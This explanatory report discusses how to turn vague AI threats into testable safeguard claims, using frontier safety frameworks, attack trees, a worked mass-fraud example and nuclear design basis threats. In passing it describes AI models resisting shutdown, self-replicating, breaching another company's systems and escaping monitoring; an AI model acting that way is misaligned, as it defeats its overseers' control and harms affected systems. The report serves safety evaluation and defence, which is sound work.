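# How to design AI safeguards that can be tested when the threat is only vaguely described

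## What makes an AI threat vague, and why does that make safeguards hard to test?

An AI safeguard is any measure that a developer takes to prevent, detect or limit a harm from an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its use with software, and running it in a sealed computing environment that limits what it can reach. Testing a safeguard means checking whether it stops the harm it is meant to stop, so the tester needs a description of that harm. AI companies and regulators have fairly good descriptions of some harms, but little more than a name for others, such as "superhuman persuasion" or "autonomous replication" (an AI system copying itself onto other computers and keeping itself running).

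Most work on such threats concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of the companies that build them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of these frameworks, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. It also covers the rules that now affect frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define their thresholds, and the European Union's Code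 of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to risk tiers that "are measurable".

Developers base these frameworks on threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and to what effect. The Frontier Model Forum explains that analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work out how an AI model could help cause it, or start from what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

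OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI treated the launch as High for biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat safeguards with the developer's permission, is a common way to test whether they hold.

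### The five parts of a threat description

A tester can work from a threat description if it specifies the actor, the actor's resources, the steps that lead to harm, the harmful outcome, and how large the outcome, or the model's contribution to it, must be to count.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers most of this list. A model reaches the threshold when it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. METR gives one-line summaries of advanced persuasion and autonomous replication, which only some companies evaluate. The table breaks the three descriptions into the five parts.

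| | Biology and chemistry, High threshold | Advanced persuasion | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Malicious actors" of any kind | The model; open whether a person instructs it |
| Resources | The model, compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools; money and time open | Open | Open |
| Steps | Creating the agent or weapon | Open | Copying itself across servers, managing its own deployment, earning revenue |
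| Outcome | A known biological or chemical threat | Large-scale manipulation, for example of an election | Copies that sustain themselves; the harm to people is open |
| Level | "Meaningful" assistance | "Robust and large scale" | Open |

With the 2021 baseline, testers can measure "assistance" by how much further a novice gets with the model than with what was available in 2021. They use this comparison to estimate uplift, the increase in expected harm from an AI system being available. If testers instead compared each new model with the tools on the market that month, every model might look like a small step beyond the last while the absolute level of danger kept rising. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls this a "shifting goalpost", but acknowledges that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the world around the models changes. The Forum's members had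 not agreed on a baseline. In May 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon used the research and tools publicly available at the time of the test.

Anthropic also specified the attacker, which OpenAI leaves open. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons assumed someone with funding, up to one year and no specialised expertise at the start. A tester can recruit people who resemble that attacker and give them a comparable budget, or at least argue about how far a study's participants fall short of that description.

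The Frontier Model Forum lists steps at which a would-be attacker tends to get stuck, including acquiring materials and equipment, troubleshooting protocols and releasing the weapon. Developers can test how much a model helps with each step separately. They still have to be careful in interpreting the results, because an attacker who has the information may still need a laboratory.

Even in biology, the level is poorly defined. All the companies whose thresholds the Forum compared call for uplift that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and a tester can't work out from these words how much is enough. The developer has to judge, and two developers may judge differently. The size of the harm is also unsettled. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In OpenAI's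 *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, the risks in scope include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people and injured nobody else would therefore count under the later document but not under the earlier one.

Threats vary in how vague they are, and a single threat can be well specified in one part and open in another. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also finds the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague", and finds it unclear what level of assurance would meet OpenAI's standard for safeguards against misuse. But persuasion and replication are specified even less well than biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2023 threshold for persuasion, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is content able to convince almost anyone to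 act, and its 2025 description of replication adds illegal activity and resistance to shutdown. Even these more elaborate wordings leave most of the gaps in the table unfilled.

OpenAI's rules treat well-defined and vague threats differently. The company tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the abilities behind it. The harm must also be severe, not achievable with the tools that existed before frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put autonomous replication on a separate list for further research because it considered the threat model not yet mature. For harmful manipulation, its 2026 governance framework defines no tiers and describes the approach as "exploratory".

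### Vagueness, uncertainty and secrecy

People often call a threat poorly understood when they mean that it is vague, uncertain or secret. A threat is vague if nobody has defined the event, uncertain if the event is defined but nobody knows how probable it is, and secret if someone has defined the event but keeps the definition from the public.

Risk assessment normally involves uncertainty, and for AI there is a lot of it. Nuclear engineers can often estimate a risk from the historical failure rates of components, but AI developers have no such record. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when developers do quantify a risk, they often get the numbers by asking experts.

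Developers can also be uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold they have already defined. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and continued testing. By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to place Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it, according to its *Path to Astra*.

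More testing helped in that case because the testers knew what they were looking for. With superhuman persuasion, a developer could run evaluations for a year and still be unable to tell whether a model had reached it, unless someone had first defined it. Probability estimates have the same problem. An expert who puts the risk at 5% must have a particular event in mind, and if two experts are thinking of different events, the average of their estimates is not an estimate for either event.

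Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a threat that is vague because of secrecy. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified, and OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. The published text on nuclear risk is therefore thin, and to an outside reader it may look much like the text on manipulation. But people with the right clearance can test a model against a classified description of the nuclear threat and report whether it passed. Clearance doesn't help with manipulation, because no definition of that threat exists.

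A single threat can have more than one of these problems. In OpenAI's biology threshold, the actor and outcome are reasonably clear, but the level is unclear and the probability that any novice will try is unknown. It still helps to distinguish the problems, because a developer who treats vagueness as uncertainty will spend money on evaluations when it first needs to decide what to evaluate.

### How vagueness breaks a test

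A test that worked makes it easier to see what goes wrong when a threat is vague. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological misuse, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. OpenAI protects the model in two layers: the model itself can refuse requests, and separate programs called classifiers sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless. One of SecureBio's benchmarks consists of requests connected with evading screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was only in the model's own refusals.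 SecureBio and OpenAI found the fault, fixed it and tested again in less than three weeks.

The result applies only to requests like those in the benchmark, and it does not show that the model would refuse every dangerous question in biology. For those requests, though, everyone involved could recognise when the model had failed by answering a question it should have refused.

With persuasion, nobody can say what would count as a failure. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for political messages and the safeguard blocks 900. The other 100 messages may be failures, or they may be ordinary campaign writing, in which case the safeguard has not failed and may also have blocked 900 legitimate requests. Any harm may come from the campaign as a whole and be invisible in any one message. OpenAI gives a related reason for relying more on monitoring after release than on model evaluations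 before it to address manipulation. Monitoring lets a company look at many messages together, but the people who run it must still decide which patterns to flag.

A vague threat also makes it hard to choose test cases. Testers want good coverage, meaning that their scenarios represent a large share of real harmful attempts. In biology they can draw scenarios from a type of actor and a list of bottlenecks, and critics can point to a bottleneck that the test left out. For replication they have to invent the situation, including whether the model begins with a bank account, stolen passwords or nothing, and whether anybody is trying to shut it down. Each choice changes how hard the task is, and the threat description gives no basis for choosing between them. Testers will probably pick the scenarios that are practical to build. The results may be sound for those scenarios, but nobody will know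 what share of real attempts they represent. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described threats from autonomous AI behaviour in general as "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment.

A vague threat also makes it unclear when a tester may stop. If the description names a novice with a year to spend, the tester can plan and justify an effort of roughly that size. If it names "malicious actors" of any kind, a safeguard that has survived 100 hours of red-teaming may be far stronger than necessary against a bored teenager but far too weak against an intelligence service. Better definitions help but don't solve the problem. Even for biology, the Frontier Model Forum found it unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve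 with it. When the threat is vague, testers don't have even a rough target, so testing is likely to end when the release date arrives or the budget runs out.

Finally, people can adjust a vague definition after seeing the results. Suppose a trial tests a model for superhuman persuasion. If the model changes the minds of a third of the participants, its developer can argue that a gifted human campaigner might do as well. If it changes nobody's mind, a critic can argue that the conversations were too short to count. Both may be sincere, but the trial cannot prove either of them wrong because neither committed to a definition beforehand.

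Developers expect to revise their frameworks as they learn more, and revising a threshold is not suspect in itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after the Astra findings and after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But outsiders can see whether a threshold has moved when it has definite wording. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025, and ten months later it carried the same wording, with the novice and the 2021 baseline, into its governance framework. Anyone can compare the two texts and check that the company did not loosen the definition after a model had reached it. A company that has never written down what it means by superhuman persuasion can change the meaning without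 changing the text of its framework.

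## How is a vague threat turned into a claim that can be tested?

A developer can turn a vague threat into a testable claim by making five decisions in order. It names the outcome it wants to prevent, lists the pathways that lead there, and chooses the steps on those pathways that a safeguard could block. It then writes a safeguard claim, which states what the safeguard achieves, against whom and under which assumptions, in terms that evidence could show to be false. Finally, it sets the acceptance criterion, the result that will count as a pass, which it has to do before testing.

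A developer that starts from existing tests may struggle to say what the results mean. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes existing evaluations of safeguards as "a patchwork of evidence" that is often hard to connect to real decisions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes that connection explicit for a related question, whether a model is able to cause a harm. It starts with risk models, derives proxy tasks that stand in for parts of the real harm, defines the settings in which to run those tasks, and connects the results to the safety argument. Critics who doubt the conclusion can then point to the link they think is weak.

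### Starting from the outcome

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with the catastrophic outcomes the company must prevent, such as an attack with a chemical weapon. Meta then looks for threat scenarios, which are causal pathways that might be enough to produce one of these outcomes, and identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute to each scenario. Meta prefers this order because the outcomes change less than models do, whereas a list of dangerous abilities may need revision with every new model.

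One of Meta's outcomes, significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams", is close to what people usually mean by AI-enabled mass fraud. In the matching scenario, criminals automate much of a scam operation, including choosing victims, messaging them and moving money, for significantly less cost or time than they would need without frontier AI. A tester can use this scenario because it includes specific steps and a comparison. However, Meta's description doesn't specify how large a loss is significant or how much cheaper the operation must become.

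Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it can identify a causal pathway to that outcome and define at least one scenario that testers can simulate. This keeps the framework practical but excludes threats that nobody has described. Meta says it handles serious harms that don't meet these criteria through other safety processes.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) breaks a threat down by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. It uses this analysis to identify unacceptable outcomes, called red lines, and concrete scenarios that could lead to them, called yellow lines. It calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment when a model is in the yellow zone, and for a halt to development or deployment when a model is in the red zone.

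People can easily forget the environment a model operates in when they describe a threat by what the model can do. A fraudster can do different things with a model that can only write text than with the same model given access to a payment system. When the lab tested several AI agents working together on fraud, it could not assess the risk from the models' capabilities alone, so it gave this test no risk zone, though it had assigned zones to its other tests.

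### Tools for finding the pathways

Security engineers had methods for listing what can go wrong long before frontier AI. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? An AI company should answer the first question by describing the whole product, including the model, its tools, the user accounts and the monitoring. The acceptance criterion belongs to the last question, because a team can't tell whether it did a good job unless it has decided what a good job would be.

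STRIDE is a checklist that helps identify what can go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999. It lists six kinds of attack, whose initials spell its name, and the table applies each kind to the safeguards around an AI assistant.

| Kind of attack | What failure would look like at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | The company accepts a banned user as a new customer |
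| Tampering | Someone changes the settings of a monitoring program |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | The company has no record that could prove who sent a request |
| Information disclosure | Outsiders learn exactly what the filters look for |
| Denial of service | Reviewers receive more alerts than they can read |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gets the access of a vetted researcher |

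STRIDE is useful for finding ways to defeat a safeguard, but it covers only attacks on a system. A fraudster who asks an assistant for a friendly letter and receives one hasn't attacked any software. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) also distinguishes attacks on AI models from attacks that use the models against other people. It considers MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, a solid starting point for attacks on models, and recommends developing a shared catalogue for malicious use.

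An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller parts at each level below. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, popularised the method in 1999. The attacker has to complete every branch under an AND node, but only one under an OR node. The lowest entries are single actions, and the analyst estimates what each would cost the attacker.

The analyst then works upwards. At an AND node, the analyst adds the costs, because the attacker must pay for every step. At an OR node, the analyst takes the minimum, because a sensible attacker chooses the cheapest option. Suppose a burglar must get through an office door and also deal with an alarm. A copied key costs $200, breaking the lock costs $500, and dealing with the alarm costs $1,000. The door is an OR node, so getting through it costs $200 and the whole burglary costs $1,200. If the owner buys a lock that costs $5,000 to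 break, the burglary still costs $1,200, because the burglar was going to use a key. If the owner instead buys an alarm that costs $1,000 more to deal with, the burglary costs $2,200.

A safeguard on one branch of an OR node can therefore raise the attacker's cost by no more than the difference in cost between that branch and the next cheapest one. A safeguard on a step that every attacker must complete adds the full cost of getting past it, provided that it covers all the ways of completing the step. These rules assume that attackers know what each option costs. They also need adjusting for quantities other than cost. For example, if an attacker can work on several steps at once, the time needed at an AND node is the time taken by the slowest step, not the total for all of them.

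### From a usage rule to a requirement

Once a developer has chosen a step to block, it has to write the claim to be tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers reword rules many of them already have in their usage policies. For example, a policy might forbid users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The reworded rule would require the safeguards to prevent users from being able to do so. This makes it a requirement on the safeguards rather than on users' conduct, so a user who manages to carry out such an attack with the model has shown that the safeguards don't meet it.

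Stating the requirement is the first of the Institute's five steps. The developer then:

- lists the safeguards it plans to use;
- gathers and documents evidence of how well they work;
- plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards;
- decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

The planned safeguards can include measures to stop people with access from making the system behave harmfully, to deny dangerous people access, and to keep the protection effective over time. The Institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

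The Institute also advises developers to include the threat actors and any assumptions in the requirement. Without them, a requirement to "prevent users" from doing something covers every user, whatever their budget, and a single success by anyone would violate it. Clymer and colleagues build on the five steps, and the actor in their example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The claim therefore doesn't cover an expert or a group with $100,000.

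Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI selects safeguards by identifying the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment and finding safeguards that address each one. For every safeguard, it then identifies ways to measure efficacy and sets a threshold the safeguard must meet to be accepted. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

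OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which could cause the harm on their own. To release Astra, OpenAI had to strengthen its protections against both cyber abuse and unauthorised actions by the model. For malicious users, the Preparedness Framework offers three types of claim: that they cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors will stop them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. For misaligned models, one possible claim is that the system gives the model no channel for causing the harm.

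These claims are templates that a developer still has to fill in. The monitoring claim, for instance, is that monitors catch malicious users before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm" and "within an acceptable time frame". Nobody can test this until the developer has defined the scale and the time frame.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets time limits for monitoring the company's own research. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI meets both limits. But the limits apply only to activity that the system surfaces, so OpenAI could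 meet them every time while missing most of the dangerous activity. A claim about catching such activity would also need a detection rate, which testers could measure by planting incidents and counting how many the system finds.

### A worked example: AI-enabled mass fraud

In this invented example, a company sells access to an AI assistant and worries about "AI-enabled mass fraud". It first defines the outcome it fears as one criminal group taking at least $5 million from at least 1,000 people within 90 days. The definition leaves out AI because victims lose the same money whether a person or an AI writes the messages, and because the company then has to consider how the group would carry out the fraud without its product.

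The company assumes that one conversation in 20 succeeds, so the group needs 20,000 conversations. Its experts draw this tree:

- **Take $5 million from 1,000 people (AND): $155,000**
  - **Find people to contact (OR): $20,000**
    - Buy a list: $20,000
    - Compile a list: $35,000
  - **Hold 20,000 conversations (OR): $15,000**
    - Use the company's assistant: $15,000
    - Run a freely downloadable model on rented computers: $90,000
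    - Hire people: $400,000
  - **Receive and move the money (OR): $120,000**
    - Use recruited account holders: $120,000
    - Pay another criminal group: $150,000

The cheapest complete attack costs $20,000 + $15,000 + $120,000 = $155,000. The company can now compare places to put a safeguard, including one that only banks could introduce.

| Safeguard | Cost of conversations | Cost of moving money | Cheapest attack |
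|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $120,000 | $155,000 |
| Assistant becomes harder to misuse, at $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Assistant becomes impossible to misuse | $90,000 | $120,000 | $230,000 |
| Banks add $100,000 to the use of recruited account holders | $15,000 | $150,000 | $185,000 |
| Banks add $100,000 to both ways of moving money | $15,000 | $220,000 | $255,000 |

Even a perfect safeguard on the assistant adds only $75,000, because the group would switch to the downloadable model. The banks could do more, but only if they covered both ways of moving the money. If the company had looked only at its own product, it might have concluded that a perfect safeguard would end the threat.

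The company can't give orders to banks, so it asks whether $75,000 is enough to matter, which depends on the attacker. It considers groups that can spend up to $220,000 before any money comes in. Finding people and moving money cost at least $140,000, which leaves at most $80,000 for the conversations. The downloadable model and the hired staff already cost more than that. The assistant is the only option these groups can afford, so the safeguard has to raise the cost of using the assistant above $80,000. The company therefore derives the pass level from the budget and the tree instead of choosing a figure because it sounds strict.

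Next, the company needs to measure that price without running 20,000 fraudulent conversations. It hires red teams and splits each team's spending into *F*, the amount spent finding a way past the safeguard, and *v*, the amount then spent on each usable conversation, including replacing banned accounts. The projected cost of the whole campaign is *F* + 20,000*v*. A team can estimate *v* from a few hundred conversations with consenting testers who play the victims.

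"Usable" also needs a definition. Clymer and colleagues suggest grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards). The company adopts this scale and counts a conversation as usable if it scores at least 0.8.

Finally, the company has to guard against a safeguard that passes by blocking everybody. It adds a limit on how many legitimate conversations the safeguard may interrupt. The finished claim fits on a page:

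| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | One group takes at least $5 million from at least 1,000 people within 90 days |
| Actor | A criminal group with experience of fraud but no specialist in AI |
| Budget | Up to $220,000 before the fraud brings in money |
| Blocked step | Holding 20,000 conversations through the company's assistant |
| Claim | The safeguards raise the cost of this step above $80,000 |
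| Measure | *F* + 20,000*v*, with labour at $50 an hour, for each of four independent red teams |
| Failure event | Any team reaches a projected cost of $80,000 or less |
| Pass level | No failure event after each team has had $80,000 to spend, and the safeguards interrupt at most 1 in 200 legitimate customer-service conversations |
| Assumptions | The other steps cost at least $140,000; other ways of holding the conversations cost more than $80,000; early victims' money doesn't pay for later conversations |
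| Review date | 1 March 2027, or immediately if an assumption fails or someone publishes a way past the safeguards |

Suppose one team spends $30,000 to find a way past the safeguard and then $3 per conversation. Its projected cost is $90,000, which is above the limit, so it keeps looking for a cheaper method. Another team spends $12,000 and then $2.50 per conversation, for a projected cost of $62,000. That is below the limit, so the safeguard has failed, whatever the other three teams report. A real group would use the cheapest method it could find, and averaging the teams' results would hide this failure.

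If a team finds nothing after spending $10,000, the company has learned only that finding a way through would cost that team more than $10,000. Each team therefore gets the full $80,000. Testing could cost the company $320,000 in fees and labour. If the company decides that this is too much, it could test against a smaller attacker budget, but it would have to state that budget in the claim.

Critics can dispute particular lines of this claim, which they can't do with "our assistant is protected against mass fraud." A police officer might object that fraudsters pay for each week's work with the previous week's takings, in which case the $220,000 limit means little. An economist might expect the downloadable model to cost $60,000 within a few months. The cheapest attack would then cost $200,000 even with a perfect safeguard on the assistant, which the group could afford. If someone published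 a way past the safeguards, later groups would pay nothing for *F*, and the method projected to cost $90,000 would cost them only $60,000. The company can investigate each of these objections.

### Pathways that nobody listed

The procedure is weakest where the developer assumes that it has listed every pathway. An extra branch at an OR node can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so forgetting a pathway can make experts overestimate the resources an attack requires, but not underestimate them. Forgetting a step at an AND node leads to an underestimate, because the real attacker must also complete that step. A developer should therefore worry more about missing alternatives than about missing steps.

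In the fraud example, suppose another firm sells a product built on the same model but with weaker monitoring, and the group can hold its 20,000 conversations there for $40,000. The whole attack then costs $180,000, well within the budget. The red teams are still right that misusing the company's own assistant costs more than $80,000. But the safeguard no longer prevents the outcome, and more testing of the assistant would not reveal this.

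Clymer and colleagues' example has the same dependence. Their hypothetical developer uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a class of harms above a set level. One claim is that the assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along a single pathway. This claim is supported only by experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities, while the claim that red-team members are more capable and better motivated than real novices has five separate pieces of support. Almost all the testing covers the chosen pathway, and if the experts have overlooked another one, the case fails however good the testing was.

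Meta acknowledges that its threat modelling may miss "unknown unknowns". It also withholds the full steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. That is a reasonable precaution with weapons, but outsiders can't point out a pathway missing from a list they haven't seen, so the developer has to find capable people to review it in private.

A developer can test whether the list itself is complete, for example by having two groups of experts draw up lists without seeing each other's work. The developer can then apply a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one group finds 12 pathways, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second group found 8 of the first group's 12, or two-thirds. If its 10 pathways are also two-thirds of all that exist, there are 15 in total. The groups have found 14 between them, so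 about one is missing. This estimate is reliable only if the groups search independently. Experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

Developers can also check the tree against real incidents. When investigators work out how a fraud happened, the developer can see whether its tree contains that pathway. If it doesn't, the developer has to add the pathway and recalculate the costs. Meta similarly uses serious incidents and near misses to look for risks that it should add. This works tolerably for fraud, which happens every day, but it would be a poor way to find missing pathways to a pandemic.

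Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. Meta looks for the control mechanisms that would have to fail first instead of trying to list the catastrophes that might follow, many of which it considers unforeseeable. It currently concentrates on two mechanisms: the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. In an attack tree, the failure of either would be a step that many pathways share. A safeguard on a shared step can work even against a pathway that nobody has imagined, as long as that pathway includes the step. Meta's research found that many pathways to loss of control, though not necessarily all, pass through the same few mechanisms.

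### Letting one easy harm stand for many

Sometimes a category contains too many harms to test, even when the developer knows what they are. Clymer and colleagues propose choosing a "representative harm" that is easy to get past the safeguards. For malicious software, a developer might choose tasks that are particularly simple or that closely resemble legitimate programming. If red teams can't get the model to do those, they probably can't get it to do anything worse in the same category.

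The developer doesn't have to test every harm if it can show that none of the others is easier to get past the safeguards than the one it tested. In the fraud example, the company might test conversations in which a supposed shop assistant asks a customer to confirm a small payment. These look much like ordinary customer service, so the safeguard has few signs of fraud to detect. If the red teams can't obtain 20,000 such conversations for $80,000, the company can argue that openly predatory conversations, such as those in an investment scam, would cost at least as much.

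The ranking also needs evidence, which Clymer and colleagues say can be empirical or come from expert judgement. The company can test the ranking empirically with fairly little effort by picking a dozen other kinds of fraud at random and giving the red teams a short time with each. If any of them is easier than the case ranked easiest, the ranking is wrong and the company has to start again with the easier one.

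The way the developer builds the safeguard can also make the ranking false. If engineers know that the test will consist of conversations about small payments, they may train the filters on those conversations, which would turn the easiest case into one of the hardest. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiding the test requests, and the process that generates them, from the team that develops the safeguards. Similarly, when safer requests replace dangerous ones in the test, they say the developer should show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the dangerous requests. By the same reasoning, the developer should also show that it didn't train them to refuse the substitutes more thoroughly.

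A representative harm also cannot represent harms that a different safeguard has to catch. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may stop every request for a fraudulent payment, but it will miss a fraud that appears only as a pattern across hundreds of accounts, where each conversation is innocent on its own. The filter's success is no evidence that monitoring would find that pattern, so the company needs a separate representative harm for that kind of fraud. A representative harm cannot reveal a route that avoids the assistant altogether either, such as the downloadable model.

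The more the chosen harm resembles legitimate use, the more legitimate use a successful safeguard is likely to block. A company that stops every doubtful request for a small payment may make its assistant useless to real shops. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The fraud claim includes the limit of 1 in 200 for this reason. If a safeguard cannot meet both that limit and the claim's other condition, the company would have to choose a representative harm that looks less like legitimate use and accept that its result covers fewer kinds of fraud.

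All of this assumes the category has reasonably clear limits. People can disagree about whether an aggressive sales call is fraud, but they agree on enough cases to rank them. A developer can't rank cases of "superhuman persuasion" because there are none that people agree on.

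## Can a safeguard be designed before anyone knows who or what will attack?

The company in the fraud example could name an attacker and a budget because banks and the police have long experience with fraudsters. With a newer threat, a developer may not know whether to expect a lone user, a foreign intelligence service or the model itself. Nuclear regulators and computer-security evaluators deal with this by choosing an attacker class, which they define by the adversary's resources and skill without specifying its identity or plans. Some safety engineers start instead from the states that a system must never enter, no matter who or what causes them.

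### The design basis threat

Someone has to decide how many guards a nuclear power plant needs and how strong its barriers should be without knowing who might attack it. Regulators use a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, has included such descriptions in its rules since 1979.

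IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) is the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for governments that want to write one. The government first gathers intelligence on possible attackers. It then carries out five tasks:

- It screens out adversaries who lack the ability or any motive to cause serious harm.
- It groups the others into types and lists the attributes of each type.
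- It adjusts the attributes for policy reasons, such as caution and cost.
- It tailors them to the particular site.
- It consults the people affected and settles the final text.

The IAEA's model form has blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, their tools and weapons, any help from insiders, and whether they are willing to die, but none for a name. Planners may label a type of attacker "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but they define it by these attributes.

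During screening, planners must ignore a site's existing defences. If they left out truck bombs because a barrier already stops trucks, the operator could later remove the barrier and still comply with the rules. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it left out a class of attacker because its current filter stops that class. Planners must also give each type of adversary a combination of attributes that could realistically occur, rather than merging the most extreme attributes of different adversaries.

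The American version is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. As of July 2026, a plant must prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and who have automatic weapons, explosives and help from a knowledgeable insider. They may arrive in several groups through several entrances, and may coordinate the assault with a vehicle bomb on land or water. The plant must also prepare for a cyberattack. The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bomb because the NRC keeps such details secret.

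Plants must defend against these attackers "with high assurance", according to the Federal Register (2007), and each plant develops its own defences from the description. The NRC then tests those defences with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. A trained team with the attributes in the design basis threat tries to reach a set of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use weapons that fire laser beams. The defence fails if the attackers reach the equipment and simulate destroying all of it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the NRC to test each power reactor at least once every three years.

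The exercises can reveal problems that a review on paper would miss. In the 1990s they exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. They are still easier for the guards than a real attack would be, because staff learn the date in advance so that they can keep the plant operating safely. Passing is also evidence only of protection against attackers like those in the description.

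### Scoring the effort that an attack needs

A nuclear regulator describes the attacker and then builds a team to match, whereas evaluators of computer products often find an attack first and then calculate how capable an attacker would have to be to carry it out. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for the security of computer products, calls the required capability the attack potential. The evaluator gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attack requires, and adds them up.

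Suppose an evaluator finds a way to extract a secret key from a payment terminal. The attack takes six weeks and needs an expert, documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, less than a day's access to fewer than ten terminals, and specialised equipment. The third column of the table gives the points the manual assigns to this attack. The last column gives the points after someone publishes a tool that automates much of the attack.

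| Factor | Original attack | Points | Points with a published tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks | 7 | 1 (one week) |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 3 | 3 (unchanged) |
| Access | Easy | 1 | 1 (unchanged) |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | | **21** | **8** |

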